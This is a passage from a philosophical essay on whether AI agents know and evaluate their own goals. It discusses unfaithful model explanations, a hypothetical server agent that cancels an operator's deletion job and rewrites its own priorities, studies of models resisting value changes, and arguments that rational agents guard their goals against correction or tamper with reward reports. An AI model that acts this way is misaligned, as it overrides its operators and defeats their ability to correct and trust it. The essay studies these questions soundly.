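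The definition agrees with Anscombe about the man who is indifferent to the poison he is pumping, since guaranteeing the poisoning would give him no reason to stop. The values and probabilities are those in the agent's own picture of the world, and Ward and colleagues explain why with a well-known case from the philosophy of action. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to do it by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

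Since nobody can read a language model's expected values directly, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what it judges best and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

Researchers tried this on GPT-4, now an old model. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When told that an ambulance was already on its way, it said he should chew the aspirin. By the definition, its first reply was therefore intended to get him to call for help. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once he had said the word, but carried on if he said "apple".

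The test went wrong when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive into English. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, and named it. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so on a simple reading it had intended to teach him how to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

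This difficulty arises whenever an experimenter changes a model's text. The experimenter wants to alter one fact, but every added sentence also changes what the model infers about whom it is talking to and what they want. Using many differently worded changes would reduce the problem. The test also has a limit, because its behavioural definition of intention identifies what an agent's behaviour is aimed at but leaves open whether the agent knows. By that definition, a thermostat "intends" to warm the room, since it stops heating if the room is guaranteed to be warm.

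Investigators cannot rerun real events. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, inferred agents' motives from their transcripts after a real incident.

### Stated reasons and real ones

When experimenters know what influenced a model's answer, they can check whether the model's explanation mentions it. An early study by Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice problems after a set of examples in which the correct answer always came first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models began to favour the first answer, and when asked to explain themselves, they generally defended it on its merits without mentioning its position.

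Later experiments used reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues asked models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. This measure is demanding in one respect, because a model may use several considerations and mention only some. But the hint changed the answer in these cases, and people would normally expect a student who changed her answer after seeing the professor's to say so.

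A model can also misdescribe a process that nobody has interfered with. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimates the total, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

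This is the less serious of the two failures. The model knew, or at least said correctly, that it was adding 36 and 59, but it was wrong about the mechanism. Similarly, the cyclist Billy knows he is turning right even though he is wrong about which way he steers at the start of the turn. A hint, however, can work as a reason. If the model took the professor's opinion as grounds for answering C and then gave other grounds, its answer to "Why?" was false. The experiments don't always show whether a model treated a hint as grounds or was merely influenced by it, as a shopper may be by music.

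An incomplete explanation can still contain information that an outsider lacks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps someone predict its behaviour, then replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the replacements came from stronger models. Part of this advantage could come from the reasoning a model writes before answering, which the other model never saw. However, the effect also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer.

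All the replacements came from other model families, however, so a very similar model might have explained the answers just as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu found the same weakness in Binder's comparison. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result from training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how their answers would change under different conditions. Both improved a great deal, but each could learn to judge such claims about the other as well as the other could about itself. The paper also notes that earlier comparisons using hints had conflicting results.

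The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when engineers train a language model to interpret another model's activations, starting from a copy of the model under study usually works better. This suggests that a model already contains much of what it would need to describe its own states. But the copy needed training to use what it contains, and a model without such training may not use it at all when explaining its behaviour.

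### The chat game

If a chatbot has few reasons of its own, most of its answers to "Why?" will be false, however carefully it introspects. Frankish (2024) defends a view of this kind in *What are large language models doing?* He adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's generous test for beliefs and desires, under which a system has a belief or desire if we need to attribute it to predict what the system does.

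Frankish asked ChatGPT several questions about the novelist Balzac, who married in Berdychiv. It told him where the bride was on the wedding day, and where a fan named Sally should go to see the place her favourite author was married. One could predict these replies only by crediting ChatGPT with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Frankish concludes that, by this test, language models have millions of beliefs.

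Frankish thinks chatbots have just one basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player must give replies that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation. People tell each other things because they want to inform, warn or comfort, and these wants come from their needs as social animals. A language model has no needs. Frankish compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we can predict by assuming that it wants to play chess, without adding that it enjoys winning. The chatbot said "Berdychiv" because that was a good move in the chat game. Assuming any further desire, such as wanting to help Sally, would add nothing to our predictions.

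On this view, "I told you because I wanted to help" is another move in the game. That would explain why models so readily give plausible reasons that often miss what caused their behaviour. But Frankish's test may give a different result for an agent with tools. He says that we credit people with more desires because their talk fits into a great deal of other behaviour. The server agent also does more than talk. If it protected customers' records in many different ways, and stopped when the records were already safe, we would predict its commands better by supposing that it wanted the records kept. Frankish could reply that the agent is still playing the game well by following its instructions, but that is harder to maintain when nobody asked it to reorder its file.

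Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further and argues that a model would not be giving reasons even if its self-reports were perfectly accurate. On his view, giving a reason means making a commitment that others can challenge and bearing the consequences if it fails, which the people who use a model's words do but the model does not. This may well matter to responsibility, but it seems less relevant to knowledge. A castaway knows that he is lighting a fire, and why, even if nobody will ever hold him to an explanation.

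### People make up reasons too

Psychologists use the word confabulation for giving a false explanation without knowing that it is false. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one study, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and explained their choice by the knit or feel of the material. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

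Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with those of observers who had only a description of the situation. The two groups tended to give the same reasons and make the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a shared theory of what usually influences people. Blandfort and Pawar say something very similar about language models and assistants.

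Overlooking the effect of an answer's position therefore does not show that a model lacks all self-knowledge. People overlook such effects and still know what they are doing. The shoppers knew that they were choosing stockings and trying to pick the best pair, but they were wrong about what made one pair seem better. Anscombe's question "Why?" is about the purpose of an action, and a person can answer it correctly without knowing everything that influenced her.

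But the comparison helps a model's case only if the model's stated purpose is also accurate. We trust the shopper about her purpose because people's statements of purpose usually fit what they go on to do. If she says she is looking for a present and you tell her that her sister has already bought one, she will probably stop looking. To support the claim that a model confabulates only as people do, we need evidence that its behaviour also fits its stated purposes, and fluent explanations don't provide that evidence.

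Relying on an agent's false explanation is risky, even though people confabulate too. Suppose the server agent says it cancelled the deletion to protect customers' data, when it actually did so because an old message in its files praised an earlier agent for cancelling jobs. The operator might trust it with more records, although a different message could lead it to delete them. She could check the explanation by rerunning the night's work without the message, and again with the message but with a second copy of the records stored elsewhere. If the agent cancels the job only when the message is there, and does so even when the records are safe, its stated reason was false.

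## What does evaluating one's own goals add to having them?

Suppose the reruns confirmed the server agent's explanation that it cancelled the deletion because the job would have destroyed the only copy of some customers' records. A sheepdog also acts for the sake of what it guards, but it doesn't first revise its priorities, as the agent did when it rewrote the list that had put saving money first. Many philosophers think that a goal becomes an agent's own only if the agent can assess it as well as pursue it. They disagree about what the assessment consists of, and their accounts set very different requirements for a machine.

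### Wanting to want

The modern discussion starts with Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt observed that animals have desires and make choices, and that some seem to deliberate. He thought only people also want to have, or not to have, particular desires. A desire to smoke is a first-order desire, and a wish to be rid of that desire is a second-order desire.

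Frankfurt was interested in one kind of second-order desire, which he called a second-order volition. This is a wish that a particular desire be one's will, meaning the desire that moves one to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave a drug to learn what his patients feel, without wanting the craving to make him take it. His wish to crave the drug is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. Frankfurt held that only a creature with second-order volitions is a person.

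Frankfurt compared two addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own, although in a plain sense the craving is his. The other addict may feel the same conflict, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt called him a "wanton". A wanton may be intelligent and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it.

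By this standard, we can't tell from a machine's skill at planning whether it evaluates its goals. A program that compares a thousand delivery routes but never evaluates the goal of delivering is a wanton, if it has desires at all.

Frankfurt's third addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. He would have taken the drug whatever he thought about the craving, yet Frankfurt held that he takes it of his own free will, because he also wants to act on that craving. If Frankfurt is right, an agent that got its goals from training and could not have given them up might still have made them its own.

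### HAL's state of mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the idea of higher-order states to machines in "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?" (1997). HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its ship's crew. By Dennett's generous test, a chess computer has beliefs and desires. But he held that moral responsibility also requires beliefs about beliefs and desires about desires, and he saw little sign of these in Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine. As Spiegel (2024) explains in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, a machine could therefore act on beliefs and desires without being a moral agent, much as infants do.

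HAL does seem to have some higher-order states. It reads the lips of two astronauts and learns that they plan to disconnect it. But this is a belief about other people's intentions, and Frankfurt's account requires an attitude to one's own motives. In Arthur C. Clarke's explanation of the killings, HAL also had orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicted with its basic function of reporting information accurately. Such a conflict isn't enough for a second-order volition, because the wanton addict can have one too. HAL would have a second-order volition if it wanted to be moved to act by its motive to report accurately.

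A language model can easily write "I wish I cared less about saving money" because it has learned from people who write such things. We would have better evidence that it has such a wish if it took steps to make one motive stronger than another. Frankfurt's unwilling addict struggles against his craving, while his willing addict would try to restore the craving if it faded. An agent that can edit the file that steers its later runs can do something similar.

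### Why should the higher desire win?

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. If the unwilling addict is torn between taking the drug and refraining, his wish that the desire to refrain should win adds one more desire to the conflict. It doesn't explain why this desire is more his own than the others. He might be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them wins, and a third-order desire would raise the same problem.

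The higher desire is not always the better guide, either. One task in Pomona College's lecture notes on Frankfurt is to find a case in which someone would be freer acting on a desire he wishes he didn't have. Huckleberry Finn may be an example. He wants to help Jim escape from slavery but wishes he were the sort of boy who would turn him in.

Frankfurt foresaw the problem of ever higher orders of desire, and replied that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no question about higher orders remains. Watson found this reply arbitrary because it ends the regress merely by declaring it over. Piper adds that we can't settle whether questions remain just by deciding that none do. For example, a man who has doubts about his wish to be ruthless doesn't resolve them by refusing to think about it.

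As Scanlon observes, Frankfurt's later essays pay more attention to whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of his attitudes rather than others. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared this with checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures twice can reasonably stop once he is confident that a third attempt would give the same answer. But a sum has a right answer, and he stops because he thinks he has found it. To stop assessing a desire for the same sort of reason, he would need a standard for judging it. That standard would then give the desire its authority, however many levels of desire there were.

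Frankfurt later described wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, which means having no active interest in changing one's desires. Developers could produce this in a machine by training away every tendency that conflicted with the ones they wanted. Frankfurt required the satisfaction to come from some appreciation of one's own condition, which would exclude a thermostat, but he did not say clearly how much appreciation is enough.

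Watson's own solution was to distinguish valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but see no value in doing it, and so give the urge no weight in deciding what to do. Watson described two systems in a person. The valuational system produces judgements about what is worth doing, based on the principles and ends the person would defend in a calm and honest moment. The motivational system consists of whatever moves him to act. A free agent can act on his values, whereas a kleptomaniac's desire to steal moves him regardless of what he thinks of stealing.

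On this view, people mostly start by asking which course of action is worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. They can reject any one of their values, but only on the basis of others that they keep. Not everything that sounds like a value is one. A woman raised to think divorce is wicked may feel averse to it even though she sees no reason to stay married. Similarly, a model's statement that customers' data matters might be left over from its training and play no part in its judgements.

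Watson later conceded that people sometimes embrace a course of action they don't think is best, as when someone gladly stays at a party knowing that he ought to go home. Watson's view may also be closer to Frankfurt's than it looks. If David Lewis was right that to value something is to want to want it, Watson's values are themselves second-order desires.

According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Michael Bratman develops both men's ideas, starting from the fact that people make plans. What he calls a self-governing policy is a standing intention about which of one's desires to treat as reasons. A man with a bad temper might have a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge, even though he still feels it. The policy determines how much each of his desires counts, so it is more than another desire competing with them. It also connects his actions from year to year, which helps make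 him a single agent over time. Bratman adds that the policy must not conflict with the man's other self-governing policies.

This answers Watson better than decisive commitment does, because it explains what gives the higher attitude its authority. It also suits language-model agents, because their weights don't change in ordinary use and a written policy may be the main way a decision carries over from one run to the next.

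### Ranking desires by worth

For Frankfurt, a second-order volition could be capricious and still make someone a person. In *Responsibility for Self* (1976), Charles Taylor asked for more. A man deciding whether to have lunch now or swim first is comparing two pleasures, and would have no conflict if he could have both at once. Taylor called him a "simple weigher". A soldier who wants to run away but thinks it would be cowardly is a "strong evaluator". He rejects the desire because of the kind of desire it is, even if acting on it would not stop him from getting anything else he wants.

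Strong evaluation uses contrasting terms, such as brave and cowardly, and people can't understand one without the other. The choice of terms also matters. A man who overeats may see his habit as degrading, or he may see only a risk to his heart. If he argues with himself about how to see it, he is asking which description is truer to his situation, not which of his desires is stronger.

Taylor rejected Jean-Paul Sartre's view that we simply choose our evaluations. In Sartre's example, a young man in occupied France must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the Resistance. Taylor replied that this is a dilemma only because both claims already bind him. If his choice created them, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void. Taylor held that we are responsible for our evaluations because they are attempts to put into words what matters to us, and we can always reconsider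 them. A woman might come to see that what she called loyalty was a fear of being alone. She has no fixed standard for judging this, because she is questioning the standard she would use.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan objected that Taylor requires people to be too articulate, because many decent people have little to say about what they value. Language models, by contrast, have plenty of words for describing what is worthwhile, but we need to know whether using those words affects what they do.

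Christine Korsgaard gives evaluation an even larger role, because she thinks evaluating one's goals is part of being an agent at all. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a self-conscious being can step back from any impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. The person can't decide this by how strong the impulse is. She needs a principle, which will express some idea of who she is, such as a mother or a doctor. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that acting on principles makes someone a single agent rather than a collection of competing impulses.

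Korsgaard holds that an agent constitutes itself, which raises the question of what does the constituting before the agent exists. She compares an agent to a giraffe, which keeps itself in existence by doing what giraffes do, so neither the animal nor its activity comes first. Whether an agent must have created itself to be responsible is a separate question. Her account has some appeal for a machine whose instructions, notes and trained tendencies conflict, because there may be no fact about what such an agent wants until it acts on a principle that settles the conflict. But a fixed rule such as "follow the newest instruction" would also settle it, and Korsgaard would presumably want the agent to be able to ask whether the rule was a good one.

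### From knowledge to understanding

These accounts barely address how evaluating a goal relates to knowing what one is doing. Hadisi (2024), in *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*, treats the two as grades of one achievement. A person acts voluntarily if she has only a true practical belief about her action, and fully intentionally if she has practical knowledge of it. She acts autonomously if she also has practical understanding, meaning she grasps how the action relates to her values and how it should change if her circumstances, aims or values changed.

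A woman making tea has practical knowledge if she knows that she is boiling water for a drink so she can take a break from writing. She has practical understanding if she also sees that drinking tea instead of watching the news is good for her mental health, which she values, and if seeing this shapes what she does. For example, if she runs out of tea, she walks to the shop instead of turning on the news. Practical knowledge and practical understanding both come in degrees.

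The understanding also has to be true. If the tea actually makes her anxious, she is less autonomous than she thinks, even if her attitudes fit together well. A theory based only on the fit between her desires would not account for this.

Hadisi illustrates the consequences of this view with two cases of "brainwashing". Scientists feed Mary nothing but truths, including truths about what is valuable to her. Hadisi thinks she can be autonomous, because this amounts to excellent teaching. Tommy grew up on racist propaganda and gives money to a racist group, believing that this will help the economy. On Hadisi's view, he is less autonomous to the extent that he is wrong about what his gift does, even though he knows that he is promoting violence and does so fully intentionally. Similarly, getting its values from training doesn't by itself make a model less autonomous on this view.

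However, Mary's teachers seem to have had considerable power over what she came to value. If they had shaped her values to suit themselves, she might have understood her actions just as well. Hadisi claims only that understanding is necessary for autonomy, and that it constitutes autonomy if nothing undermines it. He could say that such shaping undermines it, but he would then need a separate account of when shaping someone's values is manipulation.

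Hadisi also holds that control over an action *consists* in practical cognition of it. This is hard to accept in the case of Ticha, the basketball player who underrates herself. On his theory, a twin with the same skill and an accurate view of her chances would have more control over the shot. His account of autonomy is more persuasive, and someone could accept it while holding that control depends partly on skill.

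### Criticism by written principles

Developers already train models to criticise their own answers. "Constitutional AI" (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one method. A model first answers a request that invites a harmful reply. The researchers then show it one of sixteen principles, picked at random, and ask it to criticise its answer in light of that principle and rewrite it. After several rounds, they train the model on the final versions. In a second stage, the model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the researchers use these judgments for further training.

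The model is evaluating an answer here, not a goal. A clerk can check letters perfectly against a company's style guide without asking whether the guide is any good. The procedure does change which tendencies drive the model's later behavior. The unwilling addict wants this kind of change in himself, but here the developers are the ones who want it. The criticism may contribute less than it seems to, even as a check on answers. Bai and colleagues noticed that many criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. With larger models, asking for a rewrite without criticism worked about as well.

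The model would have to apply the same procedure to one of the principles, find fault with it and act differently as a result in order to evaluate a goal. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which gives reasons for its principles. Anthropic hopes Claude will endorse these principles on reflection, but acknowledges that training on the document shapes any endorsement, which is therefore not strong evidence that the principles are right. The endorsement is also not strong evidence of self-evaluation unless the model could have come to reject a principle.

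### Are a model's values stable?

An agent can't assess its goals from the standpoint of its values if those values change whenever someone rewords a question. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for stable values by having models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or seeing a law passed. They assumed that the value a model places on an outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that it prefers A to B is then

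P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled difference into a probability. If A's average is 1, B's is 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time. If its choices were a jumble, no set of averages and variances would predict them well.

Mazeika and colleagues found that this formula fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. In the largest models, circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) fell below 1 per cent. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their own values. This reluctance looks like a second-order attitude, although a model could have learned it from stories about machines.

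Coherent choices don't show that a model evaluates anything, because a wanton's preferences can be coherent too. Other studies also found models' choices to be less stable. Nino Scherrer and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios. Most models reliably chose the sensible action in clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, but many were uncertain in ambiguous ones, and some changed their answer with the wording of the question. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers to the 62 statements of a popular political quiz could change with small rewordings and with how firmly the models were told to choose. Ariba Khan and colleagues (2025) found similar instability in surveys of models' cultural values when they changed only the format.

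Jared Moore and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable result using over 8,000 questions. Large models gave fairly consistent answers across paraphrases and translations, though post-trained models were less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights. These findings are compatible if models have steady values in clear cases and less steady ones where people disagree. The server agent's concern for the only copy of someone's records may well be steady, but it may be less steady about how much money to spend protecting a second copy.

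Even a preference that survives rewording may give way under pressure. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on inserted text, models sometimes went along with an argument against their usual preference while saying that the text wasn't their own. This is a little like the unwilling addict, who disowns the force that moves him, but the models disowned only the text. They didn't say that they wanted their usual preference to determine their choice.

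The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested were also poor at predicting their own behavior. A model's statements in a calm moment may therefore tell us little about what will motivate it, but Watson's account relies on such moments to identify an agent's values.

### The server agent's new list

On Frankfurt's account, the server agent evaluated its goals if it edited the file because it wanted concern for customers' data to move it to act. It may instead have changed the order only because the old one prevented it from cancelling that night's job. The operator could test this by restoring the old order on a day when no deletion was due. If the agent changed it again even though this didn't help with any task, that would be some evidence of a second-order volition.

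Applying Watson's account to an agent requires evidence that it has two sources of motivation, which is hard to get when a single network produces both its judgements and its commands. Watson said that God has only judgement and animals have only appetite. An agent that always did what it judged best might also have only one source, and it could be either of these. The server agent would provide better evidence of two sources if it consistently judged that data matters more than money, sometimes acted against this judgement, and then treated the lapse as a failure that it should correct.

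The re-ranking comes closest to self-evaluation on Bratman's account, because the new order looks like a policy about what to count as a reason. If it was one, then a month later, when a run has to choose between a cheap way of storing records and a safer one, the new order should affect how much weight the run gives to the saving. The policy would also have to fit with any other policies the agent has about following the operator, whose standing instruction is still to keep costs low.

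As described, the agent does not meet Taylor's standard. It compared a month's storage cost with the loss of some records, which is simple weighing. It would be a strong evaluator if it had rejected the saving as a betrayal of people who trusted the company, and if it could also question its own terms. The customer's request that the company erase her data would test this second ability, because an agent that learned of it ought to ask whether keeping her records protects her at all. Changing the priority of "protect customers' data" would not answer that question.

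Korsgaard would need to know whether the agent had treated its old ranking as open to question or had just followed a rule for resolving conflicts. She would also expect it to hold itself to the new ranking even when that was inconvenient, such as when protecting customers' data meant reporting its own mistake to the operator.

Hadisi holds that the agent must understand how cancelling the deletion serves what it values, and that this understanding must guide it. The agent would be responding to the right connections if it let the deletion run both when a second copy existed and when the operator convinced it that the records were worthless to everyone. The cancellation would still be less than fully autonomous, because the agent wrongly believed that it was protecting every customer whose records it kept.

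All these verdicts assume that the file contains the agent's goals. But "save money" may only have been a note about how to serve the operator, and serving her may have been the final goal. In that case the agent revised its view of a means, and it would need a further reason, if there can be one, to revise the goal itself. The operator could tell the agent that she understands the risk to the records and still prefers the old order. If it restored that order at once, that would suggest that serving her had been the goal all along.

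## Can an agent rationally change its final goals?

If the server agent's final goal was to serve the operator, its new list changed only how it served her. Many writers on the future of AI hold that a rational agent only ever changes its plans, because it has to judge every change by its final goal, and by that standard giving up the goal nearly always looks like a mistake.

### Paperclips and stamps

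The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their makers counteract them. One is to protect their own goals. His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would start destroying the books it used to look after. Because the agent cares about books now, it has a reason to guard against the change.

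*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals "goal-content integrity". Suppose an agent values only paperclips and has one chance to switch to valuing only stamps. It expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and no paperclips but perhaps a million stamps if it switches. Because it still values only paperclips when it chooses, it scores keeping the goal at 100 and switching at 0, so it keeps the goal. It can foresee that it would be delighted with the stamps after switching, but it gives that delight no weight because it would produce no paperclips.

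Totschnig, who calls this "the finality argument", also puts it another way. An agent could justify changing its final goal only if the change served a higher goal, and by definition no goal is higher than the final one.

The argument applies to foolish goals as well as sensible ones. According to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent can apply that skill to counting grains of sand as well as to curing diseases. If both the argument and the thesis are right, a powerful machine with a foolish goal would keep it, and one that really aimed to serve humanity would keep that aim.

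### When the old goal recommends the change

Bostrom describes four cases in which an agent may rationally change its final goals. First, the change may win trust. Suppose a supplier will sell wire on credit only to agents that value keeping promises for its own sake, and can inspect their values. If an agent that wants to make paperclips expects to make 150 with the wire and 100 without it, it should start valuing promise-keeping for its own sake. Second, other people may have preferences about the agent's goals. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a defeated military system, which would rather accept a change that preserved some of its original goals than be destroyed. Third, an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion, which resembles Frankfurt's second-order desires. Fourth, an agent may delete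 part of a goal if that part takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter.

Omohundro adds the case of deterrence. An agent that comes to value revenge for its own sake, and lets its rivals see this, may deter them from attacking and so never have to take revenge.

In all these cases, the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the old one. The paperclip agent, for example, adopts promise-keeping because this yields 50 more paperclips. The exceptions are therefore consistent with the principle behind the argument.

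Bostrom's human example is harder to reconcile with the argument. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will love the child for its own sake, although they don't much like children now. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already value becoming someone who cares in this way, or value living as a parent. That is probably true of many parents. But we could credit anyone whose values change with some earlier value that the change served. If we always do so, no human case could count against the argument.

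### Present scores and later scores

The paperclip agent scored the stamps by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens if an agent is built to score them differently. In their model, the agent acts on the world at each step and can also choose the utility function it will have at the next step. It tries to maximise a total of the form

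V = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where each u is the score for one step, between 0 and 1, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The result depends on which utility function supplies the scores, and on whether the agent foresees how a new function would change its behaviour.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an hour of making paperclips scores 0.6. If the agent makes paperclips forever, its total is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6. It could instead rewrite its function so that everything scores 1. It would then have no reason to make paperclips, and we can assume it would stop.

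Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent. The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the function it will have by then. It expects a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 with the rewrite and 6 without it, so it goes ahead. The realistic agent scores the whole future by its present function and foresees how it would behave after the rewrite. It expects 0.6 for the hour in which it makes the change and nothing afterwards, so it leaves its function alone. The ignorant agent also uses its present function but predicts its later actions as if the rewrite would not affect them. It expects a total of 6 either way, so it may rewrite itself by accident.

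Their own example is a chess program that finds a bug in its move interface. The bug lets it set its utility function to 1 permanently by typing a command instead of a move. A hedonistic program types the command, while a realistic one submits a move because it foresees that the change would make it play worse chess.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will modify itself only in ways that leave its choices just as good by its original utility function. It might make its code faster, for example. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that such an agent has at least one best policy that involves no self-modification, which left open whether it might choose another.

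So being good at planning isn't enough to make an agent preserve its goals. The agent must also foresee how a modification would change its behaviour and judge the result by its current goals. Someone might answer that the hedonistic agent isn't rational, because it cares about its scores and not about anything they measure. I find this convincing. A man who wants his garden to flourish gains nothing by taking a pill that would make him content with weeds. But then the argument depends on a view about what it is to want something, which the theorem can't establish.

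The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify itself, and it covers only changes to the utility function. A realistic chess program might still tamper with the software that reports who won, without changing its utility function.

Realistic agents have a serious drawback for their makers, because they will resist correction if their original function was wrong. In some experiments, language models have likewise resisted attempts to change their values.

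### What counts as a paperclip?

Totschnig considers two quick replies to the finality argument and finds neither decisive. The first is that people change their final goals, so machines should be able to. Defenders of the argument answer that evolution left people with a mix of instincts and social influences and no single final goal. On their view, when someone drops a political cause for her family, one part of that mix has just outweighed another. The second reply is that refusing ever to reconsider a goal looks stupid. Bostrom answers that it looks stupid to humans, and that we shouldn't expect a machine to share our reactions.

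Totschnig mainly objects to the argument's assumption that what an agent wants is entirely separate from what it believes about the world. The assumption seems to hold for today's machines. Engineers can give a self-driving car a different goal without changing its map, for example, but its model of the world covers only road traffic. Totschnig is concerned with a general AI that develops an understanding of the whole world, including itself, and he argues that its goal would depend on that understanding in two ways.

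The first concerns what the goal means. Totschnig takes an example from Steve Petersen's "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017). A machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible has used up all the paper in the world and all the people who might have clipped it. Is the next piece of bent wire a paperclip if nobody can ever use it as one? If the machine decides it isn't, it has a reason to stop long before it uses up the paper and the people.

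Petersen thought designers might avoid this problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, without mentioning what the objects are for. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of the metre refers to light, a vacuum and the second, and physicists could turn out to be confused about any of them. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If someone told us to collect some, we would have to decide whether to follow the instruction as that person understood it, and give up because phlogiston doesn't exist, or to work out what the person would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.

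This seems right about a goal such as "serve humanity", but much less so about making paperclips. When physicists adopted the present definition of the metre in 1983, no manufacturer had to rethink what a paperclip was. A machine with a simple physical goal could probably keep the same goal through several scientific revolutions.

Totschnig's opponents can also say that the machine has kept its goal and only learned what it involves. Bostrom expects an agent to translate its goal into new terms when its understanding of the world changes. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict the result of this translation, so for all practical purposes the machine will be deciding for itself what its goal is. But being unpredictable doesn't make a machine autonomous, since the weather is unpredictable too. The machine decides for itself only if it could have settled on either reading of its goal and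 had reasons for the one it chose.

The second part of the objection concerns whether the agent accepts the goal. Totschnig argues that a general AI would understand that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. Finding itself with the goal of making paperclips, it would ask what makes paperclips worth making. Philosophers disagree about where values come from, and Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason itself, an agent's evolution, and its own will. He argues that a general AI should be expected to change its original goal once it finds values in whichever source is correct. On his view, people do the same. The woman who drops her political cause may have changed her mind about what gives anything value, which can happen without her mind being disordered.

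This part of the objection, unlike the first, would establish that an agent can rationally replace its goal, but it assumes that the agent cares whether its goals are justified. A machine could understand that people ask for justifications, notice that its own final goal has none, and keep pursuing it. A father who learns that natural selection explains his love for his children doesn't usually love them less. Bostrom makes a similar point: even if some moral facts would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan brilliantly and still lack what it needs to grasp them. Totschnig would say that such a machine isn't a *general* intelligence, but that makes his conclusion partly a matter of definition.

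He criticises others for picturing future AI as a larger version of today's specialised programs. The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that he makes a similar mistake, because he models his own picture of a machine that looks critically at its life and changes course on human beings.

### Goals in working programs

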